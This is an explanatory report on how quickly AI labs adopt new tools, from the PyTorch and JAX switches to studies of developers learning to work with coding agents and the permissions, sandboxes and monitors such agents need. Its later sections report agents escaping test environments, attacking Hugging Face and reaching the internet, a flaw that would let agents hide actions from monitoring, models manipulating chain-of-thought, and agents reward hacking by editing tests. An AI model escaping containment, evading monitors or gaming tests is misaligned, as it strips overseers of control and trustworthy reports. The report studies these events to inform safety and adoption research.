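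| Conference | PyTorch share, 2018 | PyTorch share, 2019 | TensorFlow papers, 2018 | TensorFlow papers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR (computer vision) | 41% | 69% | 116 | 125 |
| NAACL (language) | 26% | 76% | 34 | 21 |
| ACL (language) | 43% | 76% | 34 | 33 |
| ICLR (general) | 31% | 57% | 54 | 53 |
| ICML (general) | 37% | 57% | 40 | 53 |
| All five | 38% | 67% | 278 | 285 |

PyTorch also trailed TensorFlow at NeurIPS, another general conference, in December 2018. A year later it led by 166 papers to 74, according to Futurum Group's *With the Rise of PyTorch TensorFlow's Deep Learning Dominance May Be Waning*. So PyTorch reached a majority at the main conferences a little over two years after its release. Papers appear months after the experiments they describe, so researchers probably switched somewhat sooner.

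Between the two years Horace He compared, PyTorch papers rose from 167 to 588, while the number of TensorFlow papers barely changed. He concluded that researchers were "abandoning TensorFlow" in large numbers. Either many people switched and newcomers to TensorFlow replaced them, or most of PyTorch's growth came from people whose earlier papers had not used TensorFlow. The counts fit both explanations about equally well and can't show which is right, because they do not track individual authors.

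Other counts shift the date by up to a year. *Lessons from Deep Learning applied to Scholarly Information Extraction* (2022), which used software to extract such details from papers, puts the crossover in 2018. O'Reilly's *One simple graphic* found the two frameworks about equal in the first half of 2019, with roughly 1,800 papers mentioning each. O'Reilly's count included many papers from outside the top conferences, and the researchers who wrote them may have switched later.

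### Why researchers switched

According to Horace He, researchers adopted PyTorch because it was simpler, had a better-designed interface and seemed to run about as fast as TensorFlow. TensorFlow's developers had also changed their recommended interface several times, which forced users to keep relearning it. Chintala (2022), one of PyTorch's creators, recalls in *Decisions and Pivots on PyTorch* that the team focused only on researchers in the first year.

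PyTorch spread through shared code rather than through a single result like AlexNet, which made everyone else's method look outdated. Once most new papers came with PyTorch code, researchers had a reason to use it if they wanted to build on those papers or have others build on their own work.

Researchers could rewrite their code with relatively little effort, because a new paper often starts with new code and nobody has to maintain the old program for customers. Switching was riskier for companies, which needed software that ran on phones or on servers without Python, and early PyTorch did these jobs poorly. A 10% difference in speed that a researcher would ignore could also cost a company millions. In 2018–19, public job boards still had slightly more new listings for TensorFlow than for PyTorch, 1,541 to 1,437.

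Horace He expected graduating PhD students to carry PyTorch into industry. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of what students were taught. In a Hacker News thread on *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*, a commenter recalled moving "all our research and teaching" to PyTorch in 2017 and linked to the online course fast.ai. This is only one recollection, but it suggests that some students learned PyTorch from the start.

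The gap in PyTorch adoption between leading researchers and everybody else lasted for years. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) examined code from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, and found that PyTorch only began to overtake TensorFlow there in late 2023, almost seven years after PyTorch's release. According to *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025), about 80% of the 2023 NeurIPS papers that named a framework used PyTorch, but a survey of software developers that year found that slightly more of them used TensorFlow.

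### Switches inside a single lab

On 30 January 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it was standardising on PyTorch. Until then, its teams had picked whichever framework suited each project. Its main reason for the change was to do research faster on large numbers of GPUs, though it also wanted teams to share optimised versions of its models more easily. It reported that the switch had cut the time to try a research idea "from weeks to days" in generative modelling, the study of systems that produce text or images.

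If OpenAI's figure is accurate, it is a speedup of several times. PyTorch did not run dramatically faster than its rivals, so much of the saving was probably in programming and debugging. But OpenAI gave no details of how it measured the speedup, picked one research area as its example, and did not publish how much time or money the switch took. In the terms used for AI tools, the figure is closer to a task speedup than to research acceleration.

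OpenAI's announcement came three years after PyTorch's release and about a year after PyTorch overtook TensorFlow at the conferences. Many OpenAI teams had already switched by then, so the date overstates how long its researchers took to switch. The company still allowed other frameworks where there was a technical reason. It also released a PyTorch version of its free course on reinforcement learning, so newcomers could learn the framework its staff used.

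Facebook took longer, even though PyTorch came from its own researchers. Its products ran on Caffe2, another framework. In June 2021, Facebook (2021) reported that it was more than a year into moving all its AI systems to PyTorch, and that 93% of the new models it trained to analyse content used it. That figure excludes older models that engineers had not yet converted. Engineers had to test whether each converted model matched the original, which could take a few weeks. Facebook built tools to help with this and let teams set their own timelines.

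DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, chose a different framework, JAX, which Google had released as open-source software in December 2018 (Johnson, 2020, *JAX*). JAX lets researchers write a calculation for one example and automatically apply it to many, or spread it over many chips, including Google's own. According to slides by Hessel and Budden, DeepMind's researchers had early success with JAX, and the company's engineers then built supporting libraries. Synced (2020) reported the release of two of these libraries in February 2020, when JAX was still officially a research project.

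In December 2020, two years after JAX's release, Budden and Hessel (2020) wrote in *Using JAX to accelerate our research* that DeepMind's researchers had "widely adopted" JAX over the past year. They gave no percentage, but said that hundreds of people at DeepMind and Google used Haiku, DeepMind's JAX library for building neural networks. The engineers had designed Haiku to resemble DeepMind's existing TensorFlow library to make old code easy to move. They also let researchers adopt one library at a time. Some teams switched when they started a new version of a project. For example, DeepMind built its protein-structure system AlphaFold in TensorFlow and the next generation in JAX, according to slides on Speaker Deck.

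JAX spread much less widely elsewhere. *Introducing Milabench* (2024) reports an internal survey at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, in which 96% of researchers used PyTorch and 26% used JAX. Almost all the JAX users also used PyTorch. A lab can therefore make a tool common among its own staff while most of the field uses another, because it can supply libraries, chips and engineering help that a university group would have to do without.

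At all three companies, researchers started using the new framework before the company announced a wider switch. Management's decision mattered most for the systems that nobody would have rewritten voluntarily, such as Facebook's products.

### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

These cases suggest that researchers can adopt a clearly better tool in one to three years, whereas American factories took more than three decades to get half their mechanical power from electric motors. Like the people who switched to PyTorch, researchers at frontier labs often start new projects, can program and see each other's results.

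An adoption lag can continue after most researchers use a tool, because the benefits can keep growing. The winning ImageNet error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013 and to about 7% in 2014, when nearly every team already had GPUs. Much of that improvement came from better network designs, which people kept inventing after they had the hardware. Similarly, two years of PyTorch papers show how quickly researchers began using it, but they are weak evidence of how quickly their research sped up.

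GPUs and PyTorch were widely adopted, and looking only at tools that succeeded makes adoption seem faster than it usually is. Researchers also tried Chainer, Theano and Caffe2, and any time they spent learning those frameworks was part of the time it took to find a good one.

Knowledge of an AI agent can go out of date faster than knowledge of a framework. Someone who learned PyTorch in 2019 could still use most of that knowledge five years later. An agent's abilities can change within months, so a researcher who learned in spring not to trust it with a certain task may be wrong by autumn. TensorFlow's changing interfaces annoyed users for a similar reason, though the comparison is inexact because people instruct agents in ordinary language and don't need to learn new commands for each model.

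Checking also takes more work with an agent. Developers can test a framework's routines once and share them with everyone, and Facebook's engineers could stop comparing a converted model with the old one when the two matched. An agent writes something different each time, so a person or an automatic test has to check each output. That part of the integration work continues after everybody has adopted the tool.

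Agents should be easier to adopt than a framework in one respect, because they can work on existing code, whatever framework it uses. Facebook had to convert its old models before they could run on PyTorch. Agents can also do some of the work of converting code between frameworks.

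## How long does it take people to learn to work well with AI agents?

A researcher who moved to PyTorch could look up what each command did, but no manual lists which tasks an AI agent will do well in a particular codebase. People have to find that out by using the agent. They also have to learn how to describe a task, how to keep several agents running at once, and when to stop and do the work themselves.

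### What people have to learn

Even specialists find it hard to predict which tasks suit an agent. Fares and Herbold observed four engineers at AKE Technologies, a company that programs industrial robots, on two working days eight weeks apart (*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, 2026). Each engineer had six typical jobs a day, three with an agent and three without. On both days, the agent matched or beat manual work on only one kind of job, writing many near-identical movements between listed positions. It did worst on jobs such as extending an old program or reversing a robot's path. Fares and Herbold had expected the agent to do well on these jobs, because a language model had handled small versions of them in earlier tests.

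By the second day, the engineers' main complaint had changed from the agent's errors to the difficulty of explaining the job to it. Knowing the subject helps with explaining. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found, in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the field. People also differ in how much they hand over at once. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) summarises a study in which Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Some tried to delegate the whole task, while others worked with the agent to split it into parts.

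A person with a single agent spends a lot of time waiting for it. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, surveyed developers at Microsoft. One senior developer often needed five to ten prompts to clarify an assignment and several more to fix errors. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes, which the developer used to review colleagues' work or attend meetings. Other people fill the gaps with more agents. METR (2026) estimated that in January 2026, Claude Code sped up the tasks that seven METR technical staff used it for by a factor of about 1.5 to 13, and said that running more agents at once may explain some of the higher figures. This is a soft upper bound on the staff's real uplift, because people choose which tasks to give to an agent.

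The robotics engineers never learned when to stop using the agent. On the second day they were still asking it to make every change, even adding or removing a comma, and it rewrote large parts of the program each time. Its first answer was often a good starting point, but in long conversations it drifted away from correct solutions, and the rewriting used up the time the agent had saved.

Doing some of the work by hand can also make later work easier. In a study of 59 computer science students, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that those who used agents were productive but understood their code less well, so they had more trouble extending it.

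### METR's trial in early 2025

The best-known experiment on AI and programming speed was run by METR in the first half of 2025, so its tools are now long out of date. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so splitting the work into smaller pieces could not make AI look better, as it could in a study that counts finished pieces of code.

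Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%.

Recordings of the developers' screens show some of the reasons for the slowdown. With AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code by hand. AI did help with unfamiliar work. Another developer, using a feature of the version-control program Git for the first time, thought it had saved three hours. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated themselves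 as expert in, though Becker and colleagues consider the evidence for this only moderate.

For each task, the developers could choose whether to use AI. If they had known where it slowed them down, they would have used it only where it helped, and it could hardly have made them slower on average. Their mistaken belief that AI made them faster may also have slowed their learning. Someone who feels faster with a tool has little reason to change how they use it, so practice may not improve their choice of tasks unless they also have measurements of how long tasks take.

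### The dispute about experience

Only 44% of the developers in METR's trial had used Cursor before. Some critics therefore argued that METR had mostly measured beginners, and that AI tools take longer to learn than people expect.

Becker and colleagues looked for a learning effect in three ways. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not. Leaving out up to each developer's first eight AI tasks made no meaningful difference to the slowdown. Grouping tasks by the developer's hours of Cursor experience at the time showed no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Beyond 50 hours there was a speedup of about 25%, but all of those tasks came from one developer.

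That developer became the main evidence for a steep learning curve. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks reduces the 25% speedup to about zero. The first developer's speedup also has other explanations. People who find a tool useful are more likely to keep using it for 50 hours, and Becker and colleagues note that heavy users may lose some of their skill at working without AI, which would make AI look better by comparison.

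The trial is fairly good evidence that a few days of practice didn't remove the slowdown, but it can't rule out a longer learning curve. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed, an average of between eight and nine each, which gave each of them roughly 17 hours of practice. Even fifty hours is little more than a week of full-time use.

### The follow-up that METR does not trust

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, after developers had started using more independent agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

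| Group | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result is clearly different from no effect. METR thinks developers were probably sped up more than these numbers suggest, and calls the data an unreliable signal.

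The main problem was that a growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI, so the study lost the people who expected AI to help them most. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

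Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would shorten six of them by 5% and four by 60%, which is a saving of 27% overall. If the developer keeps those four out of the experiment, METR measures a saving of 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and could not tell how long the original task had taken. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup for these developers, but it can't say by how much.

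Learning may not fully explain why the returning developers went from 19% slower to 18% less time, because the tools had also improved. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how many changes more than 100,000 developers saved to their projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The cumulative increase was 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. The returning group had also changed, since six of the original 16 developers did not come back, and those who did may have been the ones who liked AI most.

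The new developers used tools from the same period and saved only 4%, so the returning group may have benefited from experience. The choice of projects does not obviously explain the difference, because the new group's projects included smaller and younger ones, where Becker and colleagues would expect AI to help more. The difference could be due to chance, because the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

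### Studies that follow users for months

Larger studies of companies follow people for longer, but they measure output instead of timing tasks. They usually count pull requests, sets of code changes that developers submit for others to review and merge.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked developers at a company that had set a target of doubling output. A developer who adopted AI produced 1.51 times as many pull requests after three months, 1.55 times as many after six, and 1.99 times as many after nine. This suggests an early jump, a plateau and a second rise. The 246 developers who were active throughout the study raised their output 2.3 times, so new hires don't explain the increase.

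The second rise could come from practice or from newer models, since a developer who started in mid-2025 reached the nine-month mark with the models of early 2026. Spending on AI per pull request also rose more than tenfold over the study, so people were using far more AI. And a company that asks for twice as much output gives its staff a reason to submit smaller pull requests.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar agent, in the second week of January 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests over the next four months than they would have otherwise. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference small enough to be chance. The gain did not grow after February, as it might have if engineers were still learning a lot about working with the agents.

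However, Microsoft had already given its staff other forms of Copilot for several years, so some of the learning may have happened earlier. Experience with an older tool can also make people less likely to keep using a new one. Engineers who had used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try the command-line version, but their odds of sticking with it were 12% to 15% lower than those of engineers who had not. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest this was because they had a familiar tool to fall back on.

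Gains from an AI tool can also disappear. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, where an early rise in output was gone by the third month. They think the difference from the Microsoft result is real and that better tools may partly explain it.

Two other studies show people using AI more over time. In *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), engineers at one company were given an AI coding assistant, and the share of suggestions they accepted rose from 4.7% to 38.0% in six months. About 4% of engineers used the assistant in the first month and 83% in the sixth, before use settled at around 60%. The acceptance rate may have risen because the engineers got better at using the assistant, because the assistant improved, or both, and accepting a suggestion does not necessarily save time.

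*Evolving with AI* (2026) found from editor logs that the number of characters AI users typed grew by 587 a month on average, compared with 75 for non-users. That estimate comes from a straight-line fit, so it cannot show whether growth levelled off.

All of these studies follow people while their tools change, whereas Anthropic (2026) compared newer and longer-standing users in a single week of February 2026. Those who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 when it also accounted for the model, type of use and country.

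Differences between the users might explain this gap, though better models can't. Anthropic acknowledges that early users may have been more skilled from the start, and that people who got poor results may have left. Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded, and the sample included ordinary chats as well as work. The more experienced users delegated less and went back and forth with Claude more, which fits the idea that people learn when not to hand over a whole task.

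The engineers in the robotics study improved little between two test days eight weeks apart, with no training in between. Using the agent, they finished 3 of 12 jobs in time on the first day and 1 of 9 on the second, when one engineer was absent. Their code broke fewer of the company's rules on the second day, but by then Fares and Herbold had given the agent a programming manual. They describe a "strong learning curve", which is more than these results support. The company's agent ran on a freely available model much weaker than those inside frontier labs.

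The two large company studies suggest that programmers get most of the initial gain in code output within one to three months. Whether experience adds much after that is unknown. A company could find out by randomly choosing who gets an agent first and later comparing early and late starters using the same model in the same month, but none of these studies did that.

### What people can report about their own speed

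METR knows of only one study, its own early-2025 trial, that asked people about their AI speedup and also measured it by experiment on the same people. The developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. One possible reason is that AI saves effort even when it makes work slower. Some developers said that work felt easier with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

One of the robotics engineers made a similar judgement. On the first day, this engineer finished one of three jobs in time with the agent and all three of a different set without it, so the two results are not directly comparable. But the engineer's agreement that the agent speeds up development rose afterwards from 4 to 5 on a five-point scale.

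Self-reports are weak evidence about the shape of a learning curve. In METR's survey of technical workers, people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains in value. They may have learned to use the tools better, but it is also possible that people who gain more keep using them, or that enthusiasm grows with use. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Respondents also recalled a 1.3x gain for March 2025, around the time METR's trial measured a slowdown, though the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time.

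People can still report things that logs miss, such as which tasks they avoid and what gets in their way. For example, the robotics engineers' complaints showed that their problem had moved from the agent's mistakes to their own explanations. People's choices are often better evidence than their estimates. Developers who turned down paid work because it meant working without AI showed that they valued AI, even if some of them would have refused $50 an hour anyway.

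METR also asked its survey respondents how much of their salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29%. It treats this as weak evidence, partly because employees don't receive most of the value they create with AI. For companies that track their own research, METR recommends asking about the value of employees' work from managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the employees. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly to see whether the gains they forecast match those they later report.

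## What access, tools and trust do AI agents need before they can do research work?

Even people who have learned what to delegate can only delegate work that the agent has access to. A frontier lab keeps its code, training data, past results and computing clusters private, so a new agent starts without access to any of them. Staff have to connect it to these, limit what it may do, monitor it, and give it a way to check its own results. Much of this integration work comes before the agent does any research.

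### Connecting an agent to a lab's systems

To repeat a training experiment with one setting changed, an agent has to read the code, submit a job to the cluster, open the dataset and find out why the original run used the settings it did. These steps usually depend on different people. Infrastructure engineers issue cluster credentials, whoever manages the data decides who may read it, and the researcher has to write down anything that only a colleague remembers.

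AI agents often stop work because they lack access, approval or information. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, when Claude Code paused of its own accord, the reason was missing credentials or access in 12% of cases, a need for approval in 11%, and a need for diagnostic information or test results in 21%. Companies could supply some of this in advance, which might prevent up to 44% of the pauses. When people interrupted the agent, their most common reason (32%) was to add missing technical context or correct it.

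Once agents have access, they can take over some of the support work inside a lab. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about its own staff, reports that agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This freed some of the time specialists had spent answering questions.

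Agents do much worse at some jobs than at others on the same systems. In an update also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Permissions may explain part of the difference, since an agent only needs to read the logs to monitor a run, but needs to use the lab's GPUs to launch one. Launching a run also involves more decisions, so it may simply be harder.

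### Setting permissions

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, which needs no setup but takes a lot of attention. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, users approve about 93% of these requests. At that rate, if an agent made 200 requests a day and each took 15 seconds to read (both figures are invented), its user would spend 50 minutes a day on approvals and refuse 14 requests. Someone who approves nearly everything may also stop reading carefully, and then the requests take time without preventing much.

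A user can let an agent act without asking for permission. At a lab, the researcher should not make that decision alone, because an agent that uses a researcher's credentials can do anything the researcher can, such as deleting data that other teams need. Security engineers can give agents narrower credentials, but then the agents will stop more often to ask for access. After its security problems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI began reducing "standing privileges", which are access rights that stay open all the time.

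Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it benefits from fewer approvals, but the 93% figure supports its argument.

### Isolating and monitoring agents

Isolation limits the damage an agent can do when its permissions are too broad or it finds a way around them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the stricter rules the company began to introduce that August. Code written by a model must run in a stronger sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. OpenAI also cut higher-risk work off from the internet, so that breaking into one service should not be enough to get out. It is removing shared services that an attacker could exploit, and it tests the barriers by having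 its own models simulate attacks.

Engineers have to build these barriers, and research teams then have to rebuild their workflows to run inside them. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for the cost.

Monitoring catches what isolation and permissions let through. OpenAI's system begins with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. If a detector finds something suspicious, more powerful automatic investigators examine the agent's actions and reasoning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

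OpenAI estimates that monitoring AI models takes about 20% as much computing power as running them. At that rate, a lab with 120 GPUs for agents and their monitors would have 100 left for the agents, so its agents could do about 17% less work than without monitoring. The overhead varies a lot between workloads and applies only to computing that the lab monitors.

Anthropic published figures on its monitoring of AI agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked all their actions before they took effect, usually within seconds. It analysed more than 1 billion decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total. That is roughly one blocked action for each running agent every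 six weeks, so the monitor rarely interrupts the work.

A second system looks for problems after the fact. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. If both figures are right, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people see about one in every one to two million.

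Nobody can tell from these numbers how many harmful actions the monitors missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier that year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which could help find such weaknesses.

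### Writing tests the agent can use

An agent that can check its own results needs less help from people. For training code, a test might train a very small model for a minute and confirm that its error falls as quickly as it did before a code change. The agent can then try many changes and discard those that fail. Someone who knows what a correct result looks like has to write the test, and at a lab that is often a researcher or engineer whose time the agent is meant to save.

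If writing tests takes eight hours and saves 20 minutes of checking on each later task, a team recovers the time after 24 tasks. (These numbers are also invented.) A team that gives an agent hundreds of similar tasks will recover it within weeks, while a researcher with a one-off question may be better off checking the answer by hand. Even with tests, the code still needs human review, which has its own queue. Tests tend to remain useful when a new model arrives, unlike instructions written to work around an old model's weaknesses.

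An agent might also pass a test by editing it, or by writing code that works only for the cases in the test. This is reward hacking, getting a high score without achieving what people wanted, and OpenAI lists it among the behaviours it is training its models to avoid. The people who write tests therefore have to protect them and occasionally read what the agent did.

Much research work, such as deciding whether an idea deserves more GPUs, has no test for success. In its September post, OpenAI measured agents' success only on tasks whose outcome it could determine, which may make agents look better at open-ended research than they are.

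### How trust builds up

People also have to be willing to give agents the freedom that permissions and monitoring allow. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code (fewer than 50 sessions) let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action in advance, which leaves them little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

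Factors other than trust could also produce this pattern. Anthropic points out that manual approval is the default setting, so some of the rise may come from users changing it to suit their preferences. Users who got poor results may also have stopped using the product before reaching 750 sessions.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of a turn at the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that better models alone would have caused a jump at each release, and it thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. This is some of the best available evidence of an adoption lag in agent use, because people kept changing how they used the agent between model releases.

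Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy they get a "deployment overhang". It compares the 45-minute turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The comparison exaggerates the gap because METR's figure is human working time. An agent that works ten times as fast would finish five hours of work in half an hour, less than the length of those turns.

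A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs. Someone who would lose a day if the agent failed has good reason to give it shorter tasks than METR's estimate suggests, however much they trust it. OpenAI found that among successful tasks equivalent to four to eight hours of human work, over half needed at least one human intervention. Part of the gap between what agents could do and what people let them do is therefore reasonable caution, which more experience would not remove.

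People sometimes give agents freedom for reasons other than trust. On Anthropic's API, 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. A complex task may involve so many steps that people don't want to approve each one. Anthropic could not link separate API requests into longer sessions, so it judged each action on its own and may have missed checks that people made later.

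### When OpenAI withdrew access

A lab can also take access away. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, recounts that a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which runs programs in isolated environments. It restored the service with many more restrictions, then reviewed its workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

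OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The computing power used for RL fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Until 6 August, most of the remaining RL GPU time on Astra, the company's most capable upcoming model, went to testing the new security measures.

Further restrictions followed on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI explains in its statement that such a model could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. The company slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet the stricter requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

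Over the next week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the RL work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of that drop. These figures imply that the other models started the week with about 2.9 times as many GPUs as Astra-class models (0.85 × 59.2% ÷ 17.2%). Astra-class models therefore went from about a quarter of the GPUs to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

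The loss to research was probably larger than 2%. Researchers had presumably given GPUs to Astra because they expected to learn the most from it, so the experiments that replaced that work were their second choice. Counting GPUs also leaves out the weeks people spent rebuilding workflows. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that its largest planned RL run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused.

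In a second pause, in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some succeeded by finding unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which they used to move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that RL training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI fixed the flaws it found. Training now runs without internet access. The two pauses covered about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October.

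In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety measures could catch up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

### Whether controls slow research

Controls can slow research, as they did at OpenAI. Besides losing weeks and using computing power for monitoring, the company moved staff to safety work. The time its researchers recorded spending on safety and alignment (making models behave as people intend) rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the July incident. Some of the increase came from new hires and the rest from existing researchers who switched to this work. Safety research has value of its own, so only part of that time counts as a cost of integrating agents into the lab.

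The slowdown is harder to see in OpenAI's overall activity. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, during the restrictions, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, about $1,480 in September and $2,400 in October. Some of the 62% rise from September to October was probably a rebound, since September's figure includes ten days of the pause, but even that figure was more than double the mid-August level. Some of the increase may come from more expensive models.

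Anthropic's research also sped up greatly under close monitoring, although it might have sped up even more without monitoring. Using internal data Anthropic supplied between mid-August and late October, METR estimated that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, as Scripps News notes. METR's analysis of bottlenecks might have helped show whether monitoring slowed the research, but it is among the evidence Anthropic redacted, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

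Controls can also let people delegate more. If people had spent five seconds approving each of the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August, the work would have taken 1.4 million hours, or about 8,700 people working full time for the month. Without automatic monitoring, a company would realistically have to run far fewer agents or run them unwatched. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, where "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Better models surely explain much of that rise, but it is hard to see how the company could have supervised so much work without automatic monitors.

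A control slows a lab for longer when it needs continuing work or computing power. Moving workloads into secure environments is mostly one-off work, and the lab can keep using the result, as it can with the harnesses researchers build for their agents. A 20% monitoring overhead, however, lasts as long as the agents run. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, which would save staff time but require extra computing power.

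Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". Kahn reports that Pachocki thinks one of the main monitoring methods is already becoming less reliable. In this method, monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but newer models can manipulate that text and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. If monitoring gets worse while agents become more capable, labs that want to stay safe may have to take back permissions they have already given agents.

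## Why does faster coding not speed up the whole research process by as much?

Even an agent with all the access, tests and permissions it needs speeds up only the steps it works on. Writing code is one of several steps between an idea and a better model, and OpenAI points out that a failure at any of them can hold up the rest.

### From an idea to the main training run

A researcher may suspect that a model would learn more from the same data if it saw the easier examples first. The lab then has to decide whether this idea deserves staff time and chips more than a dozen others do. Agents still do little of this planning. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents by phase of research, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote between January and August 2026.

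Next, the researcher designs a test and writes the code for it. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent work at OpenAI in January. It has grown since then, and agents now also do much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs.

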